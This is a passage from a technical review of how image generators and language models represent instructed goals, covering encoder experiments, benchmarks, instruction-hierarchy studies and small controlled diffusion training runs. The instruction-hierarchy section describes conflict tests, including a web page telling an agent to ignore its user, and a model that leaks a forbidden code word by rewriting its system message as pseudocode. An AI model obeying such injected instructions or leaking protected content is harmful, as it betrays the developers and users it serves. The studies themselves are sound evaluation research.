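Swapping parts of the encoder's output reveals more about the trained system. In FLUX.2-klein, adding only SUBTEXT's extra positions to the old encoder's output raised the reasoning score by 6.5 points, as much as using the whole new encoder. Using the new encoder with extra positions taken from a different prompt lowered the score to 5.2 points below the original. The picture therefore depends on the contents of those positions. Those contents are also partly readable. In a matching test on reasoning prompts, they could be matched to the correct prompt among 50 candidates 23.5% of the time,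 compared with 2% by chance. This is modest evidence that the same state can be decoded and causally controls the picture, although the training was designed to put that state there.

### Where a system of several models keeps the goal

In an agent, part of the goal representation may be outside the generator. EPIC converts the user's request once into a list of conditions, including ordered pairs such as which object is to the left of which. The list stays fixed while the system checks each picture and decides whether to edit it or start again. Anyone can read the list, and it steers the output because the system acts on the conditions that fail. *Look Back to Move Forward* uses a similar fixed list, and its agent can return to an earlier picture if an edit makes the current one worse. The agent scored 84.3 on GenEval 2 with its generator, Qwen-Image-2512, left unchanged.

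It is reasonable to say that such a system represents the instructed goal. But the generator inside it may represent only the next instruction, such as "make the third rabbit green". A failure on the original prompt is still evidence about the generator, even after the agent has repaired the picture.

Several models working together can also use conflicting versions of a goal. The melted-snowman request mentions a single scarf, which belongs on the snowman. GEMS correctly inferred the snowman, but it wrote its drawing prompt and its checking questions separately. The prompt included a scarf on the snowman and another on the fence, and one of the questions was whether there was a scarf on the fence post. The picture had two scarves and passed the check. GenDAG addresses this by using one inferred scene for both drawing and checking.

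Chu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's image tool revises prompts with a language model and that Google's Gemini image models always reason in text first. A score for one of these commercial products therefore already measures a combination of models, not a generator alone. This may be why GenDAG adds only 3 points to GPT-Image-2's score on GenEval 2, from 81.0 to 84.1, compared with more than 64 points for Qwen-Image-2.1.

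### Judging a picture and producing one

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models could generate impressive outputs without a matching ability to understand them. Its experiments on language and images supported this overall, although the results varied by task. Recent studies of unified models, which both answer questions about images and draw them, more often find the reverse, that a model can give the right answer in words but can't draw it.

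In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in text or as a picture. For example, it might name the person a question refers to or generate a picture of them. On world knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 94.6% right in text and 62.6% right in pictures. The open model Bagel got 88.2% and 58.5%.

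These averages don't show whether a model draws correctly because it can answer the question in text. The overlap between the two kinds of success is more informative. Ovis-U1, another open model, was right in text 87.3% of the time and in pictures 43.1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right on $0.873\times0.431\approx37.7\%$ of the questions, and the actual figure was 37.8%. Gemini and Bagel also come within a percentage point of the overlap expected by chance. Emu3.5 is an exception, at 47.7% compared with an expected 35.1%. For most of these models, a correct text answer seems to be little help in predicting whether the picture will be right, though text scores are so high that there is limited room for a relationship to show.

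Wang and colleagues also changed facts by training either the text side or the image side of a model, and the other side often still produced the old fact. This is stronger evidence that the two sides store knowledge separately, because a difference in drawing skill alone wouldn't explain this result.

The gap sometimes favours images. On tasks that involved changing an image, Bagel described the required result correctly 59.1% of the time but produced it 75.7% of the time. In one task, the model is given a picture of, say, three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, so it must bind each number to the right animal. Gemini succeeded 19% of the time in text and 1% in pictures, so at least some of its trouble with this task begins before drawing.

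*GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes the gap to the narrow connection between the language model and the image component in many unified models, and to a shortage of training examples that link reasoning steps to intermediate pictures. According to *UniGame* (2025), the two tasks need different representations, because answering questions favours features useful for the task, while drawing needs enough detail to reconstruct an image. The studies by Chu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues fit either explanation.

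A model can also recognise the right picture without representing the request correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test that breaks a scene into separate facts, then checks whether a model that correctly reports each fact from a reference image also draws it correctly from a description. A model that reports that a horse is on top of an astronaut, but draws the reverse, can represent the distinction when given a picture. Its text encoder may still fail to pass that distinction to the image component. Locating the failure would also require asking the model, before it draws anything, which figure the request puts on top.

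A system may interpret a request correctly and still not act on that interpretation. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tests models on requests that have no valid solution, where the model should say so and draw nothing. When a separate vision-language model read the request first, the system detected more of the impossible requests, but it still didn't refuse them reliably, and its edits got worse.

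## Tests of nested and altered-rule instructions in language models

A language model answers in words, so its failures can't come from understanding a scene but being unable to draw it. A program can also check many of its answers exactly. Models can still make execution errors, such as arithmetic slips, but researchers can choose tasks in which different mistakes lead to different answers.

### From SCAN to base 9

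Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN test in 2018. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must output the matching sequence of actions. In one version, "jump" appeared in the training data only as a one-word command, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. The best network then got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right, although networks scored above 99% when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set.

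In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns, such as "hedgehog", appear only as subjects in training but as objects in the test. Other test sentences nest clauses more deeply than any sentence in training. Networks that got at least 96% of sentences right when they resembled the training sentences scored between 16% and 35% on the new kinds.

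These results fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that training can partly supply it. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own made-up words, so the network had to work out their meanings from a few examples and then combine them. On new puzzles it did about as well as people, who were right roughly 80% of the time. It still failed on sentences nested more deeply than those it had trained on.

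*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed a rule instead of the combination of words. In base 10, 27 plus 62 is 89, but in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10, the answer is 100. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9, even though it could usually answer easy questions about that system, such as which number comes next.

Models have improved much since then. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could predict almost perfectly what a short program would return after a stated change to its input. Vashishtha and colleagues put the base-9 task in the same class, because the prompt states the change and leaves nothing hidden. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly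 on a single try. Some questions require a model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning.

### One nested instruction, step by step

Suppose that a user writes: "Add 27 and 62 in base 9. If the sum has three digits, spell out each digit; otherwise, write the sum backwards." The model has to get through four steps:

1. It has to keep hold of the changed rule, that these are base-9 numbers.
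2. It has to add them. Seven plus two is nine, which is 10 in base 9, so it writes 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, so the sum is 100.
3. It has to count the digits and choose a branch. There are three, so it should spell them out.
4. It has to write "one zero zero".

Four wrong answers show how differently this can go wrong.

| Answer | What happened |
|---|---|
| 98 | The model added in base 10, got 89 and reversed it |
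| 08 | It forgot the carry, got 80 and reversed it |
| 001 | It got the right sum but took the wrong branch |
| one zero one | It made a slip in the sum that left the branch unchanged |

The answer "one zero one" is an ordinary execution error, because the model was still attempting to spell out a three-digit sum. With "98", every step after the first is correct, but the model has solved a different problem. This resembles an image model producing a well-drawn astronaut on a horse when the prompt asked for a horse on an astronaut. A training prior in favour of base 10 would explain the answer "98".

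The answer "08" is harder to classify. A slip in arithmetic sent the model down the wrong branch, and from then on it pursued the wrong outcome. In a nested instruction, a step that carries out one part may also determine what the rest of the instruction requires. Whether an error counts as a misunderstanding or as clumsy execution therefore depends partly on where it happens.

The model can hold intermediate results in its activations or write them down. If it writes "the sum is 100", researchers could replace the 100 with 80. If the answer changes to match 80, the written sum affects the answer. If the answer still matches 100, the model must be getting the sum from somewhere else, and the written reasoning is a poor guide to what it is doing.

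### When the model has to infer part of the instruction

Vashishtha and colleagues count a question as counterfactual only if the model must first infer a hidden fact, unlike in the base-9 example, where the prompt supplies all the information needed. They built short Python functions with an input $x$ and an undisclosed value $r$. The model is given the code and the result for one $x$, and must work out what the function would have returned for another $x$ with everything else unchanged. In a control version of each question, the prompt includes the value of $r$.

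One of their word problems works the same way. Catering trays cost $68 each, less 14%, plus an unstated fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88, and the task is to find the cost of eleven. Without fees, six trays would cost $6\times68\times0.86=\$350.88$, so the fees add up to $3, or 50 cents a tray, and eleven trays would cost $648.78. To apply the condition "with all else unchanged", the model has to find an unstated number, and if it guesses that number, it answers a different question. Some models did guess, and Vashishtha and colleagues give an example in which the written reasoning assumes that $r=3$ because the problem would otherwise be too complex.

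A model can solve this problem without working out the fee, though. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so $353.88\times11/6$ also gives $648.78. A flat delivery charge, which the dataset also uses, would block this shortcut. A correct answer to a proportional problem like this is therefore only weak evidence that the model inferred anything. Even so, scores on the word problems fell when the models weren't given the hidden value, from 93.1% to 68.6% for GPT-4o and from 95.1% to 82.2% for Llama 3.3.

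The programs came in four kinds. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model listed exactly the right set of possible answers.

| Model | At most one nested condition | Deeper nesting | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
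| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models score less than half on counterfactual questions, but o4-mini scored that low only on functions with three hidden values. On the other functions it got about three-quarters or more right, a smaller but still real drop from near-perfect accuracy.

Scores went up with deeper nesting for three of these four models and didn't fall much for the fourth. A program runs through only one branch of its nested conditions, so extra branches add code to read but few steps to carry out. A long instruction with many exceptions may be similarly easy if only one exception applies. Depth should matter more when each level depends on the result of the level below it, as in the base-9 example.

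The columns aren't strictly comparable, because some questions have several valid answers and a model that misses any of them gets no credit. With partial credit, GPT-4o's score for the simplest functions doubled to 50.6, while its score for three hidden values hardly changed. Some of its failures on the simplest functions were therefore incomplete lists of valid answers.

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate written solutions for planning and for execution. Larger models in one family executed better but did not plan better, and the team concludes that scale doesn't improve the inference of hidden facts. However, the scoring guide gives the lowest planning mark to solutions that start by trying every possible value of $r$. When $r$ is a whole number between 2 and 8, trying all seven values and keeping those that fit the observed result is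 a good way to infer it, so the rating may partly measure style.

Training can help with this step. Reinforcement learning on the simplest functions alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on functions with three hidden values from 17.9% to 36.3%, and also improved its score on the word problems, which contain no code. Training it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions raised its score on the simplest functions almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but helped less on functions with three hidden values and lowered its score on loops.

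In a much simpler setting, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on number sequences in which $y=\beta x+u$ and $u$ is hidden. The networks learned to predict what $y$ would have been for a new $x$. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on earlier ones, never did better than guessing the average. But success here doesn't require the network to hold $u$ as a separate quantity, because the answer can come straight from the observed numbers:

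$$y_{\text{new}}=y+\beta\,(x_{\text{new}}-x)$$

This has the same form as the shortcut with the trays. A question may seem to require a particular intermediate result when a model could answer it with a different calculation, so a correct answer does not establish which internal states the model used.

### Which of two instructions to follow

One instruction can also be the text that another instruction acts on. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions, tells the model to enclose the user's message in text tags. The user's message tells the model to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The system message has priority, so the correct response is the user's message inside the tags, otherwise unchanged. A model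 that carries out the user's instruction has wrongly treated it as a command rather than as text.

Whether a message counts as a command can depend on the rest of the conversation. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is just something to report. If the user has asked the model to answer them, the same email implies an instruction to reveal the date, which a system message may forbid. They write $\mathcal I$ for all the instructions in a conversation and $\ell_i$ for the rank of instruction $i$. The ones that the model should follow are then

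$$\mathcal A=\mathcal I\setminus\{\,i : \text{some } j \text{ with } \ell_j\succ\ell_i \text{ conflicts with } i\,\}$$

System messages rank above user messages, which rank above earlier conversation and tool results. The model has to identify the instructions, resolve the conflict between them to get $\mathcal A$, and produce a response that satisfies $\mathcal A$. For each response that a program had marked as wrong, Kariyappa and Suh gave another language model the response, its written reasoning and the known conflict. This second model identified the first stage that had failed.

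In one test, zero, four or eight harmless exchanges separated two conflicting instructions. As the distance grew, Qwen3.6-35B's failures on formatting rules shifted from resolving the conflict wrongly to overlooking the earlier instruction. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last stage. In one such failure, a system message forbids a model to reveal the code word "noragrets". The model notes the prohibition in its reasoning, but then answers by turning the system message into pseudocode that contains the code word.

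A second experiment by Kariyappa and Suh comes closer to testing whether the instruction was still available to the model. They used the system message to instruct Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, then had the user ask for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, but never when eight did. Yet when asked whether the latest request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. So the model could still find the rule even when it didn't follow it. This doesn't show that the model detected the conflict while writing in French, because the question itself may have prompted it to check.

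Chen and colleagues applied the same three stages on a larger scale. They paired 99 text operations, such as reversing a message or deleting its vowels, and removed unsuitable pairs, which left 9,544 conflicts. Every pair also appears with the roles reversed, so a model can't score well just by always performing the easier operation. They used Python code to produce the exact output for both the right and the wrong operation. Six models, most of them small, matched the right output between 9.7% and 55.0% of the time.

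The next table shows the percentage of failures the study sorted into each category for seven of nine models. Some rows don't add up to 100 because the study counts failed requests separately, which make up 30.7% of the cases for Nemotron3.5-Lightning.

| Model | Cases sorted | Identifying the instructions | Resolving the conflict | Producing the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 Max | 1,594 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
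| DeepSeekV4-Pro | 1,807 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2,540 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma4-12B | 3,272 | 53.9 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Nemotron3.5-Lightning | 4,295 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7,511 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8,623 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |

For eight of the nine models, failures in producing the response are the largest category. The way the study sorted the failures weakens this result as evidence that models nearly always know which instruction to follow and then fail to follow it.

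The biggest gap is that Chen and colleagues sorted only responses that matched neither output. This excludes responses that performed the wrong operation flawlessly, which are the clearest cases of pursuing the wrong goal. Gemma4-12B succeeded on 42.3% of the conflicts and failed on about 5,500, but the table covers only 3,272 of those failures. The other 2,200 or so must have been perfect executions of the user's instruction. Counting them would reduce the share of failures attributed to producing the response from 39.9% to about 24%. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B adds only about 140 cases and hardly changes its result. The larger Gemma4-31B matched the right output even less often than Gemma4-12B, but the sorted results leave it out, so it's unclear whether Gemma4-12B is an exception.

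Exact matching is also very strict for these operations, one of which sorts every character in a message by its numerical code. Such tasks are awkward for models that work with tokens, and one misplaced character counts as a failure. Many of the responses in the last column may therefore be unrelated to the conflict. Testing each model on the same operations with ordinary text would show how many. Qwen3.6-27B almost always named the right task but still failed nine times in ten, so something as simple as an introductory phrase before the answer could be contributing.

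The sorting also relies on what each model stated about the task and its priorities. A stated choice is evidence about the goal, but a model can drift towards the other operation partway through its response, and the table would still count that as a failure to produce the response. Since the study has the exact output for both operations, one could count the edits between each failed response and each output. A response close to the right output is a failed attempt at the right operation, while one close to the wrong output suggests that the model switched to following the other instruction.

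The training results suggest that the models also had trouble choosing the right instruction. Chen and colleagues trained two models to prefer the right outputs, then tested them on four other benchmarks, with conflicts such as an instruction on a web page for an agent to ignore its user. They divided each model's score with a conflict by its score without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Better character handling could hardly explain these gains. The models may have learned a general preference for higher-ranked messages. In a few cases this preference went too far, since they scored higher with a conflict than without one.

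### Defining a rule and applying it

A model that names the right task but performs it incorrectly resembles one that can explain a concept but can't use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. They call such cases "potemkins", after the fake villages.

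Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams can measure people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few good questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a set of such questions a keystone. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model may answer the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept.

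"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the errors on this task so that 1 means guessing.

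A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects to the doubling and halves all the figures. But Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the judging-task figures in that table, so the 40% figures stand. The post's other objections are stronger. Plenty of people can recite a definition that they can't apply, and students pass exams that way. The study has no human scores for comparison, only examples of errors that Mancoridis and colleagues think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make.

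The study also asked each model to produce an example and then, separately, to judge it. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples in about a third of cases, compared with fewer than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. This kind of inconsistency is therefore not a fixed property of language models. A consistent model can still be wrong, however, since it could produce a bad example and then approve it.

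Even when a model explains a request correctly, the explanation may have no effect on how the model carries out the request.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model that can do a task fails to do it. Their benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. Most people would find this nested instruction easy.

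The five best models solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they solved 85.8% of families on average. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Occasional slips could explain much of the best models' gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. A complete inability to represent the task is unlikely to explain such intermittent errors. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same question would be more useful, because the request is identical and something else must differ.

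The benchmark overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It also mostly tests visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. A wrong answer about the neon sign may come from misreading a letter's colour. Only 13 of the 136 families test whether a model obeys strict prohibitions and formatting rules.

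Agents that write software face many such rules at once. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, tested 19 combinations of agent and model on about 1,000 tasks that came with "skills", files of instructions on how to do the work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following the instructions, and several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. These scores give partial credit, so they don't show how often a model followed every instruction.

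The agents did each task with and without the file, so the study also tests how sensitive their behavior is to it. A language model graded the results, and Tessl, the company behind the study, runs a registry of such skills, so an independent check of the grading would be worthwhile.

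## Controlled training experiments on small generators

Companies seldom disclose their training data, so when a commercial model follows an unusual request correctly, outsiders can't tell whether it combined familiar parts or reproduced a similar example. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, gives the example of an inventive-looking picture of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, which may resemble one in the training data. Lovering and Pavlick could search the training captions of an open model, but their parser was often wrong.

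Researchers who train a small model on pictures they made themselves know every combination in the data, so they can leave one out and ask for it later. They can also save copies of the model during training and test each one. The pictures are simple enough for a classifier to score almost perfectly. Most of these models take a short list of numbers for properties such as shape and colour instead of text, so a failure can't come from a misinterpretation of English, although the model still has to learn what the numbers mean.

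Leaving some combinations out of training is important because a small model can otherwise succeed by copying. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models to draw between one and ten spheres. With 2,000 training pictures, the models almost always drew the right number, but their pictures were near copies of the training data. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 or 50,000 pictures, because the models could no longer memorise them all but did not yet have enough to learn the task, and it gradually recovered by 100,000. On a test that used only familiar requests, the copying model would have scored among the best.

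### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a diffusion model on large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles, and asked it for the four remaining combinations. Three differ from the nearest training class in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it coloured most things red until about the tenth. It coloured the nearer blue shapes correctly around the twentieth pass. The ability to colour the small blue triangle correctly seemed to appear suddenly around the fortieth.

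Part of the explanation is that Okawa and colleagues score a picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size are right. A small red triangle drawn when the prompt asks for a small blue one scores about zero, although two of its three properties are correct. Averaging the probabilities would give it about two-thirds and show steadier progress.

They also offer a simple model of learning. Suppose that a picture requires $n$ separate abilities, that the generator has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one at every training step, and that it never forgets any. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

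$$P=\left[1-(1-p)^t\right]^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the generator has a 65% chance of having any given ability after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. The chance of having all three therefore starts to rise later than the chance of having any one, and then rises faster.

In the experiment, one ability caused most of the delay. The model could already control shape and size while colour was still failing, so the product mostly depended on colour. Multiplication explains why the earlier progress on shape and size didn't show in the score, but it doesn't explain why colour came last. Red was the more common colour in the training data, which probably contributed. A large generator that suddenly starts drawing horses riding astronauts might likewise have lacked only one ability.

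Further training didn't easily correct errors from the initial training. In another of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the only small objects in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on one of the missing combinations either left the error in place or made the model forget what it had learned. Malakouti and Kovashka had more success with SDXL, but they fine-tuned it on intermediate scenes.

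### Small blue circles and hidden capabilities

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a simpler case with two properties, size and color. They trained a diffusion model on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. Each request specified the size and the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers.

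They track the model's progress in a *concept space*, a graph with one axis for each property that varies in the data. Each class of circle occupies one corner. Throughout training, classifiers measure how small and how blue the model's circles are when it is asked for small blue ones, and these measurements trace a path across the graph.

The speed at which the model learns a property depends on what Park and colleagues call its *concept signal*:

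$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $G$ is the process that turns a list of properties $z$ into a picture, so $\sigma_i$, the signal for property $i$, measures how much the picture changes when that property changes. Colour has a stronger signal when the pictures use vivid reds and blues than when they use two greyish shades. In the experiments, the model learned a property faster when its signal was stronger.

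The path to the small blue corner is indirect. The model first drifts towards small red circles, which have the right size and a familiar colour, if size has the stronger signal, and towards large blue ones if colour does. Park and colleagues call this "concept memorization". Both kinds of circle were equally common in training, so frequency can't explain which one the model drew, even though the result looks like a training prior overriding the request.

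Later in training, the path turns sharply towards the correct corner. Park and colleagues reproduce its shape with a target that moves from the familiar class $b$ to the requested class $g$ around time $t_0$:

$$d(t)=b+\frac{g-b}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)}}$$

This describes the turn well but doesn't explain it, because the switch from one target to the other is built into the formula.

Just after the turn, the model still gets most ordinary requests wrong. Park and colleagues therefore tried two other ways of asking. In the first, they edited the vector $h$ that the model computes from the request, adding a component for "blue" and subtracting one for "large":

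$$h'=h+\alpha h_{\text{blue}}-\beta h_{\text{large}}$$

In the second, which they call overprompting, they left the model's internals unchanged and asked for a more intense blue than any in the training data.

Across five training runs, some drew small blue circles reliably from ordinary requests after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either intervention, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps, which is also when the path turned. Classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the influence of the request, also helped only after the turn.

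The interventions had more chances to succeed than the ordinary request, because Park and colleagues tried four values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and, for overprompting, reported the best result from five shades of blue. But the same search failed earlier in training, so trying many settings was not enough to produce the right picture, and something in the model had changed by about step 6,000.

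### What the interventions separate

A model that draws a small blue circle wrongly may be unable to draw one, or the request may fail to activate an ability it has. Park and colleagues' interventions distinguish these possibilities by changing only the request or the vector computed from it, while the network that draws the picture stays the same. If that network draws the right circle from the edited vector, the model already had the competence, and its earlier failure was one of performance, caused by the link between the request and the ability.

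A third test tried to locate the failure more precisely. Park and colleagues took the module that converts requests into vectors from the end of training and inserted it into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, these copies could then draw small blue circles at about the same stage of training as with the other interventions, so the drawing network had learned to draw them before the original module had learned to encode the request properly. In other runs the transplant failed, so the two components weren't always this separate.

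The hidden ability may also be less complete than the word "capability" suggests. The model might respond to "blue" when drawing small circles, but too weakly for the classifier to count the result as blue. A more intense request would then make the circles blue enough to count. In that case, the model would have learned to combine size and colour but not how strongly to respond. That would still be a problem with the link, but a smaller one than if ordinary requests didn't reach the ability at all.

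The researchers knew what they wanted and added "blue" to the vector themselves, so their success shows that the network could draw a small blue circle once it received that goal. This counts strongly against inferring from a wrong picture that a generator lacks the ability to draw the right one. The experiment does not show whether the unedited vector already contained the full goal, which matters more for understanding instructed goals. Testing that would require reading the unedited vector or transplanting it into a model that could use it.

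Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. They trained a model on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked for women with hats. Ordinary requests still failed after two million training steps, while edits to the internal vector began to work around 500,000. In a test with smiling women, the path turned as it had with the circles but never fully reached the requested class.

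### When captions leave out the usual property

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests how a training prior could become part of a word's meaning. They trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they removed it more often, requests for a blue triangle produced first blue, then purple and finally red triangles. If the labels don't identify colour as a separate property of triangles, the model learns "triangle" to mean a red triangle. Web captions may have the same effect, since people seldom write that a strawberry is red. Park and colleagues show an image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

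Even here, a model could have the ability without showing it on ordinary requests. When half of the labels omitted the colour, overprompting worked in all five runs after about 1,000 steps, but three of the five still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 steps.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) report in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* that omitting each property's label just 10% of the time during training typically prevented a model from recombining properties reliably. Coarse labels, such as "red" instead of an exact hue, also made recombination less stable, and the two together did the most damage. The test requests named every property, so the harm came from what the model had learned.

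### More objects than the training pictures contained

Bradley tested a different kind of new combination. Her models trained on scenes of one to three simple 3D objects, then received requests for more, each specified by its location. She calls success at this *length generalisation*. The first three models had the same architecture and the same pictures, and only the way they received the locations differed:

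- One received a grid laid over the image, with every object's location marked.
- Another received the same grid, but with only one randomly chosen object marked.
- The last received a list of coordinates for every object, in randomly chosen slots.

Bradley also tested a version of each of the last two models that restricted what each part of the image could depend on. For each model, the table shows the highest number of objects she says it can draw and how often it drew exactly that many, based on her published counts.

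| How the model received locations | Highest number credited | Images with exactly that number |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 7 | 79% |
| Grid, one object marked | 2 | 38% |
| List of all objects | 3 | 77% |
| Grid, one object marked, local version | 9 | 34% |
| List of all objects, local version | 9 | 22% |

Only the grid model generalized well beyond its training data. Both models could draw the objects and received every location, so the form of the request must explain the difference. A grid gives each location a fixed place in the input, while a model given a list must learn to use coordinates that can appear in any slot.

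The scoring is lenient, since a model gets credit for a number if it draws that many objects at least half the time when asked and rarely falls more than two short. When Bradley asked the second model for two objects, it drew one, two or three about equally often, the same proportions as in its training data. Even its score of 2 is therefore weak evidence that it used both locations.

### Local conditional scores

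Bradley's explanation concerns what each part of an image depends on as it forms. At each step, a diffusion model estimates a *score*, the direction in which to change every pixel to make the image more probable given the request. The score is local if the change to a pixel depends only on the relevant pixels and the relevant parts of the request. For pixel $i$ at noise level $t$, Bradley writes a *local conditional score* as

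$$s^t[x\mid c](i)=\nabla\log p^t\!\left[x_{N_i}\mid c_{L_i}\right](i)$$

where $N_i$ is the set of pixels that matter to pixel $i$, often its neighbours, and $L_i$ is the set of conditions that matter to it, such as a requested location nearby. If the top left of the image depends only on whether the request places an object there, a fourth object in the bottom right creates no new problem for it. Each region is in a situation familiar from training, even though the whole scene is new.

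Bradley proves that having local scores is equivalent to having a compositional structure. If each condition controls its own region, the regions don't overlap, and their contents are independent, then the probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of its regions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to one pixel removes every term except the one for that pixel's region, which leaves a local score. Conversely, if each pixel's score depends only on its own region and condition, the probability must split into such a product. Real scenes rarely meet these assumptions exactly, since objects cast shadows and hide one another, but Bradley shows that the approximation improves at high noise levels, when the model determines the layout.

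The measurements fit this account. Near each requested location, the successful grid model responded mainly to that location at high noise. The two unsuccessful models either didn't respond there or also responded to distant locations.

To test whether locality could cause the success, Bradley took the failing model, which was trained with only one object marked, and rebuilt it to process overlapping patches, each about a third as wide as the image. Each patch receives only the locations that fall inside it. With the same pictures and incomplete labels, the model's credited limit rose from 2 to 9. The failure returned when Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, so patch processing alone did not cause the improvement. A local version trained only on single objects could draw up to five, while the standard version always drew one.

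This is good evidence that locality is enough to produce length generalisation in this setting, though the improvement is less precise than "from 2 to 9" suggests. When asked for nine objects, the rebuilt model drew eight, nine or ten with similar frequency. The local list model seems to miss even the lenient standard, since it drew nine or more objects in only 43% of images. Bradley also didn't remove locality from the successful grid model to see whether it would fail, so the intervention doesn't establish that the grid model's success depends on locality, though the measurements suggest it may.

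### More pictures or more combinations?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more data helps networks that recognise pictures handle new combinations. Quadrupling the number of training pictures made little difference, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations.

This experiment was a particularly hard test of whether extra data helps, because each property had three values and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. If every red object is a square and every blue one is a circle, you can't tell from the pictures whether a label refers to the colour or the shape, and adding more such pictures wouldn't help.

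In their other, more informative experiments, accuracy on unseen combinations rose as the training data covered more of the possible combinations. It reached 60% to 80% when the data covered between a quarter and three-quarters of them, and usually exceeded 90% above that. In the middle range, a probe could already recover each property perfectly, but only if the probe was trained on every combination, including those the network had never seen. The network's own classifier could not reliably use this information for new combinations, so properties can be decodable from a network that cannot reliably recombine them.

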